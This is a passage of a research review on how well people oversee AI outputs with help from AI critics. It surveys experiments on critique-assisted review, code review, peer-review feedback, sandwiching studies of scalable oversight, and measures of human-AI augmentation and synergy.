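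By contrast, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that a model's explanations improved people's accuracy. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw its explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its predictions. They agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, the highest rates on both measures, though this left more than half of its errors uncorrected. The explanations probably helped because LSAT questions contain all the information needed to answer them, so a reader can check an explanation against the text.

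### Accepting a false critique and relaxing without one

Reviewers who use a critic can make two errors. They can accept a false critique, or they can stop searching because the critic has raised no objection. The experiments above mostly measure the first error. The second is harder to observe because there is no false critique on the screen.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether AI explanations replace people's own checking. In the study, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research, with two evidence documents one click away. For some participants, the "explanation" only restated the verdict and the AI's certainty, which makes it close to a placebo. In this group, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that read real explanations. The real explanations therefore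 seem to have replaced some of the checking.

However, the type of explanation made no significant difference to participants' decisions. Over the whole experiment, they followed 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. They rated the near-placebo 4.70 out of 7 for usefulness, against 5.12 for the explanations that justified the verdict, so reviewers' ratings of critiques are a poor measure of whether the critiques help.

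The harm done when reviewers relax depends on how much the critic misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of cases in the American food-assistance programme. When the AI's detection rate for the errors it could find fell from 100% to 60%, the number of jurisdictions that met the target fell from 21 to 17 if people reviewed only what the AI flagged, and from 27 to 25 if ordinary review continued alongside. A reviewer who has fully relaxed resembles the flags-only system, since neither can find an error that the AI missed.

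Each design can detect different errors:

| Design | Accepting a false critique | Relaxing when no critique appears |
|---|---|---|
| Count false critiques | Partly, by comparing the false claims reviewers saw with those they kept | No |
| Include sound answers | Yes, as extra false alarms, although general suspicion can also cause these | No |
| Show deliberately wrong critiques | Yes | No |
| Show flawed answers with no critique and tell reviewers that the critic has checked them | No | Yes, against an unassisted arm |
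| Show placebo critiques | No, but it measures the effect of expecting help | Partly, if reviewers stop after reading the placebo |

Researchers could run a first test of whether critiques make reviewers search less, without recruiting new reviewers, by using the data OpenAI released from the summarization study. Some planted flaws must have been missing from all the critiques an assisted reviewer saw. If assisted reviewers found those flaws less often than unassisted reviewers of the same summaries did, the critiques probably made them search less.

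### Answers with known errors

These controls need answers that experts have already judged correct or flawed. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five datasets covering medicine, science, mathematics, programming and a group of smaller subjects, including contract law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each solution has an expert's verdict, and flawed solutions have a note on what is wrong or where. The science set has 382 reliably labelled solutions, half correct and half flawed, and the mathematics set has 190 with the same split. The medical set has 222, of which 160 are flawed. Experimenters could draw correct and flawed answers from any of these sets and calculate d′.

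The programming set, with 1,266 reliable items, is the most useful for studying wrong critiques because it contains model-written arguments for and against proposed programs, along with experts' explanations of what is wrong with the bad arguments. An argument that a correct program fails can serve as a false critique. One subset of 294 arguments reaches the right verdict but misidentifies the error. The human experts who served as a baseline gave a matching explanation of what was wrong with such arguments only 26% of the time, and the best model did so 40% of the time. Verdict accuracy would not measure these failures. Ambiguity in the task may explain some of them, because experts often disagreed with one another.

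*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,858 pairs of designs for machine-learning experiments. For each pair, language models extracted a design from a published paper and made a second version with one methodological flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival. The typical design is about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changes only 2% of the text, so length and style reveal little about which version is flawed.

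Validators with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs. They first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and consequential. They accepted 166 pairs. The sample deliberately included many pairs that strong models had got wrong. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid (95% interval, 81% to 91%). In most of the rejected pairs, the validators agreed that the edit changed the method but did not think it clearly made the experiment worse. The study checks the labels and does not measure unaided human skill, because validators knew that one design in each pair had been altered and saw the differences highlighted.

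At 86% validity, roughly one planted "flaw" in seven is doubtful, and a careful reviewer who passes it would be scored as missing a flaw. The original designs also only have to be better than the altered versions, not perfect. That works well when reviewers compare the two, but when they see one design at a time, a reviewer who finds a real weakness in an original would be scored as raising a false alarm. FindTheFlaws is therefore the better source of sound answers, and Tampered ML suits tests in which reviewers choose between two pieces of work.

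### When false critiques are cheap

There is a reasonable case for tolerating false critiques, because a reviewer who can check a claim in seconds loses little by reading a false one, while a flaw that nobody raises may go unnoticed. If a critic says that a program crashes on an empty list, for example, the reviewer can run it on one. On this view, developers should let their critics object freely and rely on people to discard the mistakes.

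The argument can be written as a sum. Let p be the share of critiques that are valid, a the share of valid critiques that the reviewer accepts, and f the share of false ones that the reviewer accepts. Let V be the value of catching a flaw, L the cost of accepting a false critique, and t the time needed to check one, all in minutes of the reviewer's time. An extra critique is then worth

p × a × V − (1 − p) × f × L − t.

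Suppose, using invented numbers, that V and L are both 20 minutes, checking takes two minutes, and the reviewer accepts 90% of valid critiques. If the reviewer can test claims and accepts only 5% of the false ones, extra critiques are a net benefit when more than 16% are valid. If the reviewer cannot test them and accepts 60% of the false ones, the threshold rises to 47%. Warren and colleagues' participants, who had the evidence at hand, were closer to the first case than Palod and colleagues' students, who had no means of checking.

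The argument therefore holds when a quick and decisive check exists, reviewers carry it out, and the critic is right often enough to justify the time spent checking. It also depends on L, which is large in RLHF if most answers are sound and each accepted false critique trains the reward model to penalize a good answer. Reviewers also need to keep checking once they are used to the assistant. People who expect it to be right may look for reasons to agree with it, a form of the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues identify as a challenge for oversight.

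In software security, the widely used data-transfer tool curl closed its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, after AI-written submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026). At that rate, extra reports would be a net loss of time even under the favourable assumptions above. The same paper describes how more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, endorsed a nonexistent vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test refuted it. A reviewer who could run that test could have dismissed the report quickly, but one who could only read the arguments would have seen nothing but endorsements.

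## Trials with professional code reviewers and peer reviewers

Most reviewers in the studies so far were contractors, students or people recruited online, doing tasks the experimenters had designed. Software developers and scientists review one another's work as part of their jobs. They may need less help than hired labellers and may be better at dismissing false critiques. Their work is also harder to score, because nobody knows every flaw in a real program or research paper. The trials with these reviewers therefore vary widely in what they measured, and few counted the flaws found with and without assistance.

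### Developers reviewing small programs

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recruited 29 developers, all but one still working in the profession. The researchers planted 48 issues in twelve Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. They based the issues on a published classification of what code reviewers usually find, so most made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or documentation that did not match the program, and the rest were functional errors.

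The experiment had three arms:

- In the manual arm, developers reviewed the code from scratch.
- In the ChatGPT arm, they started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and could keep, change, delete or add comments.
- In the complete-review arm, they started from a review that pointed out every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote it, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that software had generated it.

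The complete-review arm imitates a critic with perfect recall and precision, which no other study in this literature seems to have tried.

Each developer was meant to review three projects, one in each arm, but only 18 did all three. The researchers kept 72 of the 96 finished reviews, so that each arm had 24 reviews of the same programs. They do not describe random assignment to the arms, although they adjust for experience, language and program. A code editor plug-in recorded the time.

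| Averages per review unless stated | Manual | From ChatGPT's review | From the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the developer added (derived) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
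| Minutes, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported 53% more issues than those who started from scratch, about the same increase as in the summarization study. But they found no more of the planted issues, unlike the assisted reviewers of summaries. ChatGPT was not a strong enough critic for this task, because its reviews contained only 42% of the planted issues on average, fewer than developers found without it.

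The extra issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that manual reviewers found averaged 1.8, and other issues that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only modestly, though they rarely gave the same issue opposite ratings. One of ChatGPT's comments suggested adding explanations to code that was already clear, while ChatGPT missed a planted bug that made a hexadecimal conversion use base 8 instead of 16. Tufano and colleagues write that reviewers considered most of ChatGPT's comments valid, but they mean only that reviewers kept them, since nobody independently checked whether the comments were true.

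The experiment is too small to rule out an effect of ChatGPT's review on finding planted issues. The researchers' regression estimates an effect of almost exactly zero, but the 95% range runs from half the odds of finding an issue to double. With a baseline of 50%, a true rate anywhere between about 33% and 66% would fit the data. The summarization study's 2.2-fold increase in the odds lies just outside the 95% range.

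### Whether the supplied review replaced the search

If the developers had kept the 42% of planted issues that ChatGPT found and then found half of the rest, they would have reached about 71%. They reached 50%, so either ChatGPT mostly listed issues that the developers would have found anyway, or the developers searched less. Tufano and colleagues favour the second explanation, noting that the manual reviewers together commented on 484 different lines of code, while those who started from ChatGPT's reviews commented on 371.

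The complete-review arm suggests the opposite. The supplied review in that arm already listed all the planted issues, about four per program, and developers added about 5.6 others. Manual reviewers reported 7.7 issues, of which roughly two were planted, leaving about 5.7 others. A short and accurate list therefore does not seem to have stopped developers from looking for other problems. This estimate is rough, since it mixes medians with averages and rests on 24 reviews per arm. It suggests that the length of ChatGPT's reviews, which raised up to 14 issues, may have reduced the developers' own searching more than the mere presence of a review did.

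Assisted reviewers' comments were more alike than manual reviewers'. For one Java program, three manual reviewers raised a total of eight issues in places where only one of them had commented. Three reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review raised only three such issues. A second reviewer is useful mainly for finding what the first one missed, and reviewers who start from the same list are likely to miss the same things.

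Assistance did not save time either. Assisted reviews took about a third longer on average, though the differences between arms are not statistically significant and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. A time-matched control would therefore have given the manual reviewers more time than they used. Even developers given a completely correct review averaged 17 minutes reading and writing comments, against 12 minutes for those writing from scratch. They could not know the review was right, so they still had to check it.

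Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers finish their own review before they look at the automated one. This would keep the automated review from influencing the developers' own search for problems, but the experiment had no arm in which developers worked in this order.

Later work on code review has mostly used weaker comparisons. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compares ChatGPT's comments with those of human reviewers, which does not show how reading ChatGPT's comments affects a reviewer. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers tried one assistant that wrote a review up front and another that answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how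 serious the change was. Both versions provided assistance, so the preference does not show whether either one improved the reviews.

### Acceptance rates in deployed code reviewers

Companies that use AI reviewers in daily work often report what developers did with the comments or thought of them. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers labelled each automated comment as implemented or not. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports that nine experienced developers at the telecoms company used an AI reviewer for fifteen days, and four of them agreed that it saved them time.

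These figures are useful to toolmakers, because developers soon ignore a reviewer whose comments they never act on. But they do not show that review improved. Suppose 100 code changes contain 40 serious bugs, and human reviewers working alone catch 24. The company adds an AI reviewer, which posts 200 comments, and authors act on half of them. Of those 100 fixes, 80 concern style or documentation and 20 remove serious bugs. The human reviewers would have caught 14 of these 20 anyway. They would also have caught 10 bugs that the AI missed, but now that they trust the AI and search less, they catch only 4 of the 10, which leaves the total at 24.

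If the reviewers had kept searching as before, the total would have risen to 30. The authors would have acted on 50% of the comments in either case, so the acceptance rate doesn't show whether the tool is useful. An author may also comply with a wrong comment because that is quicker than arguing. Human reviewers do the same, which is another reason to compare two groups instead of counting accepted comments in one.

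A company can get a better answer by randomly choosing which code changes receive an AI review, then counting the bugs that surface later in each group or having an independent team audit a sample from both. A trial at Meta shows that randomizing in production is practical. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads a human reviewer's comment and drafts a code change to satisfy it. Before launching the tool, Meta ran a randomized comparison of reviews with and without these drafts. Reviewers who saw the drafts took over 5% longer because they were checking them. When Meta collapsed the drafts for reviewers and showed them in full only to the code's authors, the slowdown disappeared.

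Once the tool was in full use, code authors applied its drafts for 19.7% of the comments that called for a change. Meta could not have detected the slowdown from that figure and found it only because the trial had an unassisted arm. The trial is limited as evidence about critiques because the tool proposed fixes for flaws that people had already found, and because it measured review time, not the number of bugs caught.

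### Feedback on reviewers' own reports at ICLR 2025

The largest randomized trial in this area took place at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built an agent that commented on reviewers' reports, not directly on the papers. It looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. A reviewer submitted a report as usual, and about an hour later received private feedback that they could use or ignore.

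The agent ran Claude Sonnet 3.5 in stages. Two copies of the model drafted feedback separately, another merged the drafts, another removed inaccurate or nitpicking items, and a final one formatted the result. Automated tests then blocked feedback with basic faults, such as merely restating what the reviewer had written.

The researchers randomly divided the submitted papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would receive feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback arm and 22,364 in the control arm. Reviewers in the control arm could edit their reports until the review period ended, like all reviewers. They received neither feedback nor a placebo, such as a standard reminder to be specific, so the feedback's content may not explain the whole effect.

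Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control arm. This comparison slightly favors the feedback arm because it leaves out 3,521 of that arm's reviews that received no feedback, mostly because the agent judged them good enough already. If none of those 3,521 changed, the revision rate for all selected reviews in that arm was 22.4%. The feedback therefore raised the revision rate by at least about 13 percentage points. On average, reports in the feedback arm grew by 14 more words than those in the control arm. Authors' rebuttals were 6% longer, and reviewers' replies were 5.5% longer.

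Two researchers also compared the original and revised versions of 100 reports without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. They saw only reports whose reviewers had adopted more than 60% of the feedback, so the result describes the most receptive reviewers. Length may also have favored the revised versions, since Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people who evaluate peer reviews are highly susceptible to length bias.

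None of these results shows that reviewers caught more flaws. The researchers designed the agent to improve criticisms the reviewer had already made, not to suggest new ones. In one example, a reviewer complained that a method had a limited focus on visual tasks beyond classification. The agent suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted them into the report almost word for word. The revised report is longer and easier to answer, but it identifies the same weakness. In another example, a reviewer asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The agent pointed out that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. This corrected a mistake in the report but revealed no flaw in the paper.

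*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, treats a review's usefulness to its author and its detection of a known error as questions that need different evidence. The ICLR trial is good evidence on usefulness. Measuring detection would have required papers with known errors, and a real conference can hardly plant errors in submissions. The researchers could instead have asked experts to judge the criticisms in a random sample of reports from both arms.

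The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback arm and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that is not statistically significant. Even a clear difference would have been ambiguous, because a better review can help a sound paper get accepted or a flawed one get rejected. The researchers report edits, word counts and scores but no review times, so the time the feedback took reviewers is unknown.

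### Peer review with a system that checks claims

*FactReview*, by Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), comes closer to addressing whether critiques help reviewers find flaws. Their system lists a research paper's claims and checks each one against the literature, the paper's derivations and its code, which it can run. It then labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified, and links the label to the evidence for it. The system's report does not recommend accepting or rejecting the paper.

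The participants in FactReview's human studies were ten master's and doctoral students with reviewing experience, not established referees. In the first study, each of 36 papers went to three students, who listed its claims without seeing any AI output. The researchers pooled these lists with FactReview's and removed duplicates. Adjudicators then discarded invalid claims without knowing who had listed them. The average student had found 68.3% of the claims on the final list, and FactReview had found 88.1%.

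The claims in this figure are statements made in the papers, not flaws in them, so the result shows that FactReview lists a paper's assertions more completely than one student does. In the larger set of 60 papers from which the researchers drew these 36, the complete lists average about 120 claims per paper, so patience must matter a good deal. Two students working independently at the average rate could find up to about 90% of the claims between them. Students and FactReview gave the same label to only 61.5% of the claims that both had listed, and students marked more than half of their claims as unverified.

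In the second study's three arms, students reviewed papers on their own, with a report from FactReview, or with a report from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had the same checking instructions. Each of the 36 papers received one review in each arm, from a different student who had not seen it before, for 108 reviews in all. The researchers matched papers to the students' research areas and balanced the order of the conditions, but do not describe random assignment. They timed each review from opening the paper to submitting the review, including time spent reading the report and checking its evidence. Adjudicators who did not know the condition matched each finding to a reference list of known issues.

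| Arm (36 reviews each) | Reference issues found per paper | Minutes per review | Minutes per issue (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review | 5.6 | 95.6 | 17.1 |
| With Codex | 7.1 | 33.7 | 4.7 |
| With FactReview | 9.4 | 24.8 | 2.6 |

Extra time cannot explain the gain, since the assisted students found more issues in about a quarter of the time. The Codex control arm shows that much of the time saving came from having any competent AI report. FactReview's method accounts for at most the remaining 2.3 issues and nine minutes.

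However, the scoring favours the system, because FactReview's own software drafted the list of claims from which the reference issues came. Annotators corrected the draft and added what they thought was missing, but a student received no credit for finding a real flaw that both the software and the annotators had missed. The researchers also do not report how many false findings the students submitted in each arm, so the table shows something like recall but not precision. They describe a method for calculating confidence intervals but give none for these averages. With ten students, a few fast or careless ones could have shifted the results considerably.

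The study has no model-alone arm, but its published counts allow an estimate. The 300 papers in the full evaluation contain 3,050 reference issues, of which at most 1,683 can belong to the 240 papers with partial lists. The 60 papers with complete lists therefore have at least 1,367, or about 23 each. FactReview alone identified 77% of the issues in those 60 papers, or at least 17 per paper. Students who had its reports submitted 9.4. They apparently left out many correct findings, perhaps because a good review concentrates on what matters or because they lacked the patience to check them all. A count of issues found cannot show which explanation is right.

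Because their review times were so short, assisted students may also have missed issues they would have found on their own. In a separate comparison, FactReview's reports covered 77.2% of the confirmed issues that students had found in their independent reviews. If assisted students still found the remaining issues at the usual rate, the reports would have added to their reviews without replacing any of their own findings. But 25 minutes is hardly enough time to read a research paper closely and check a list of criticisms, and the researchers do not report how often assisted students found something the reports had missed.

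### Expert judgements of AI criticisms

Assisted reviewers depend on the quality of the critiques they receive. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' referees and the rest from three AI models that had read the same manuscripts. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, and then whether it came with enough evidence.

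On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the highest-rated human referee of each paper. Picking the best referee after seeing the ratings tends to favor the humans. But the researchers limited each AI to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained 8.8 on average. A reviewer limited to its five best points will usually score higher per point than one who also lists small suggestions. The AI criticisms also came with quotations from the paper and its code, which helps their ratings on the question about evidence.

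Compared with the best referees, the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of the issues they raised appeared in no human review. The AI reviewers overlapped with one another far more than the human referees (21.0% against 3.1%), so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human one. The researchers identified 16 weaknesses that the humans did not share, including poor knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of long documents, and exaggerating minor problems. They conclude that AI reviewers should complement human ones, which is a reasonable reading of the comparison. However, the study did not give any referee an AI review to work with, so it does not show that referees would use the good criticisms and discard the others.

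Studies that use software as the judge show a similar trade-off. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews of 600 AI conference papers with reviews from five automated systems, none of which matched the humans across all the qualities measured. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI reviewer on 271 papers. When the reviewer made about three times as many model calls to look for further problems, the average review grew from 17.6 criticisms to 21.9, and the share of papers on which it made an unfounded or overstated major criticism rose from 15.5% to 17.3%. When it instead spent the same effort first on checking its existing criticisms, the average fell to 12.9 and the share to 8.1%. Other AI models decided which criticisms were unfounded, so these percentages are less reliable than the scientists' ratings. If they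 are roughly right, developers can reduce the burden on reviewers by having a critic check its own list before anyone reads it.

That burden can be large. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours on their 2,960 ratings, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism, which presumably includes reading the papers. In the hypothetical calculation of when an extra critique is worth reading, increasing the checking time from two minutes to nine and a half raises the required share of valid critiques from 16% to 55%, even for a reviewer who rarely accepts a false one. The students who used FactReview spent only 2.6 minutes on each issue they reported, including time spent reading the paper. Its links to specific passages and logs may have made checking quicker, or the students may have accepted findings they had barely checked. Adding a few false findings with plausible evidence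 to the reports would show which explanation is right.

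## Teams compared with the human alone and the model alone

Students who reviewed papers with FactReview's reports found more issues than students working alone, but probably fewer than the reports already listed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines augmentation as a team doing better than the human alone, and synergy as a team doing better than both the human alone and the model alone. By these definitions, the students with reports showed augmentation but probably not synergy.

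### Augmentation and synergy

Let H be the human's score alone, M the model's score alone, and T the team's score. Then

augmentation = T − H

synergy = T − max(H, M)

Synergy is the team's gain over its stronger member, human or model, working alone. When the human is stronger, synergy equals the team's gain over the human alone. When the model is stronger, synergy is smaller than that gain by the model's score minus the human's (M − H), which was 12.6 points in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study.

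Critique studies usually report augmentation, which compares the team with the human alone. The CriticGPT study also had a model-alone arm, but the summarization experiment and the FactReview trial did not. The wider literature has the same gap. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons between people working with generative AI and people working without it. Only 171 of these, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone.

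Augmentation is the right standard where a person has to make the decision. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for American courts, which review millions of rulings each year against people who never answered a lawsuit. On the legal requirements that took the most document searching, reviewers with the assistant made up to 62% fewer errors and saved up to 34% of their time. A court is unlikely to let software issue the ruling, so the unassisted reviewer is the natural comparison.

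A person can achieve augmentation merely by copying the model. If a model is right 90% of the time and a person 70%, the person gains 20 points by accepting every answer unread, and would gain more from a better model. Copying never produces synergy, because the team's score would equal the model's. Synergy therefore matters more as models become more accurate than their reviewers. Almost any assistance will then raise a reviewer's score, but it remains unclear whether the reviewer still corrects any of the model's errors.

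### People chatting with an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the best-known demonstrations of synergy. Scalable oversight means supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. The paper adapts a design called sandwiching, which uses tasks where a model knows more than the participants but less than experts. Participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then compare those answers with the experts' answers.

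The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, and participants could question it however they liked. They answered two kinds of four-option question:

- MMLU, a benchmark drawn largely from practice exams, ranging from high-school to professional level;
- QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. These normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question.

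Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unassisted | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people, unassisted, pooled | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
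| Four people with the model, pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

One person with the assistant beat the model's best score by about ten points on both tasks. On MMLU, one assisted person also beat four unassisted people voting together, so the gain is more than extra labour could have produced. With 100 questions and four people answering each, a ten-point lead is between 2.3 and 4.7 standard errors, depending on how often the four missed the same questions.

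The averages leave out one participant from each group. Without help, these two scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, higher than the average assisted participant. Bowman and colleagues dropped them because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can supply, and acknowledge that excluding them makes it harder to see cases where assistance fails to help. The result therefore applies to people weaker than the model, who have more use for the assistant than the two excluded participants would have had.

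Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the model worked. Real supervisors of a more capable system would not get this feedback. Practice is unlikely to have inflated the gain, because everyone finished the assisted questions before starting the unassisted ones. Access to the model made people overconfident. The pooled answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

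### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed these conversations. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Accuracy was highest when they sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not on QuALITY in either study.

The researchers suggest that part of the MMLU gain may come from participants giving the answer when they know it and otherwise deferring to the model. A team can outscore both the human alone and the model alone this way, without anyone evaluating a claim.

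An invented example shows how. A person faces two-choice questions and knows the subject well enough to answer 40% of them, on which she is right 95% of the time. She guesses the rest. Alone she scores

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%.

Now she keeps her own answers on the 40% and copies a model that is right 75% of the time on the others:

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 75% = 83%.

With the model, she scores 15 points higher than she does alone and 8 points higher than the model does alone, without checking anything. The table shows the same calculation for weaker and stronger models, assuming that each model is as accurate on questions she knows as on questions she doesn't.

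| Model's accuracy (invented) | Team's accuracy with deferral | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | +6 | +6 |
| 75% | 83% | +15 | +8 |
| 90% | 92% | +24 | +2 |
| 95% | 95% | +27 | 0 |
| 99% | 97.4% | +29.4 | −1.6 |

As the model improves, augmentation (the team's gain over the human alone) keeps rising, while synergy (its gain over the better of the two) peaks and then turns negative. The person adds k × (r − m) to the model's accuracy, where k is the share of questions she answers herself, r is her accuracy on them, and m is the model's accuracy on those same questions. Once m exceeds r, here 95%, she lowers the team's accuracy by answering them herself. She catches no errors on the questions she hands to the model, which are the ones where she needed her supervision of it to work.

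Bowman and colleagues' scores allow a rough test of whether assisted participants did better than they would have by copying the model whenever they didn't know the answer. Suppose unassisted participants either knew an answer or guessed among four options. Their score of 57.2% on MMLU then means they knew about 43% of the answers. If they had copied the model's direct answers on the other 57%, they would have scored 75.6%, and assisted participants scored 75.4%. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, or 77% if participants could draw out answers as good as the model's best of 20. Assisted participants scored 76.8%.

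Deferral alone could thus produce scores close to the observed scores on both tasks, though the calculation assumes that the model was as accurate on the questions people found hard as on the rest. Recchia and colleagues think this strategy is implausible for QuALITY, because nobody could read a story in five minutes and know the answer. The participants' notes support this view, since several people asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story, much as a reviewer would check a good critique. The QuALITY result is therefore the better evidence that people can use a model's text to test its answer.

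### When accepting every answer would have done as well

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments on questions where participants would rarely know the answer. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, and each had two options. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific answered four questions each after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for each answer.

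The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often (p = 0.003). People who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time, which did not differ significantly from the model. People who only chatted with the model would have matched its score if they had always accepted its answer, so they must have rejected right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

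For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. Each participant worked through 48 questions over several weeks, in these steps:

1. The participant gave a probability for each option.
2. The participant read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that its answers were right most of the time but not always. In one arm, the participant also read six questions that the same model had written to guide a check of that answer.
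3. The participant gave revised probabilities.
4. The participant researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI, and gave final probabilities.

Participants with the guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74% (p = 0.19). The experiment was large enough to detect a gain of four correct answers out of 48, and the standard error of the difference was about one percentage point, so a gain of that size is very unlikely. The two other preregistered measures, both based on participants' stated probabilities, also showed no significant difference. In an exploratory split by the two recruitment waves, the guidance arm did significantly worse among the 67 people in the first wave, but there was no difference in the second.

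GPT-4 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly. The participants spent about 1,700 hours in total on research and did no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer, so the experiment found no synergy. It did find substantial augmentation, since the odds that participants gave the correct answer roughly tripled between the first and last steps.

On average, research also made people more confident in the model's answer when it was wrong. They moved further towards right answers than towards wrong ones, so the research had some value. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias. Participants tended to treat anything that agreed with part of the answer as support for the whole, and a search that found no contradiction as confirmation. One wrote that after following all the guidance, "The only conclusion I could come to was that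 AI was correct."

The quality of the guidance may explain part of the null result. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested lines of research would help a non-expert reach the right answer. Critiques also differ from guidance in that they claim a specific flaw, which gives the reviewer something definite to confirm or refute. Recchia and colleagues say that their results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. They recommend that experimenters compare any method with simple deference to the model under evaluation, which critique studies could easily do.

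### The average across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis gives an idea of how common each outcome is. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that scored the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. To combine such different scores, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of ten points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

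| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – where the human was the stronger member | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was the stronger member | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – decision tasks (choosing among fixed options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – creation tasks (open-ended answers) | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

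On average, teams did better than people alone but not better than the stronger of the person and the AI. The results depended mainly on which of the two was stronger. The researchers illustrate this with one experimental design applied to several tasks. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. The researchers hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

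Comparing a team with its better member is slightly biased against the team. Even if the human and the model were equally good, one would score higher by chance in a small experiment, and the team would be compared with that higher score. This bias cannot plausibly explain a loss as large as −0.54 where the AI was stronger.

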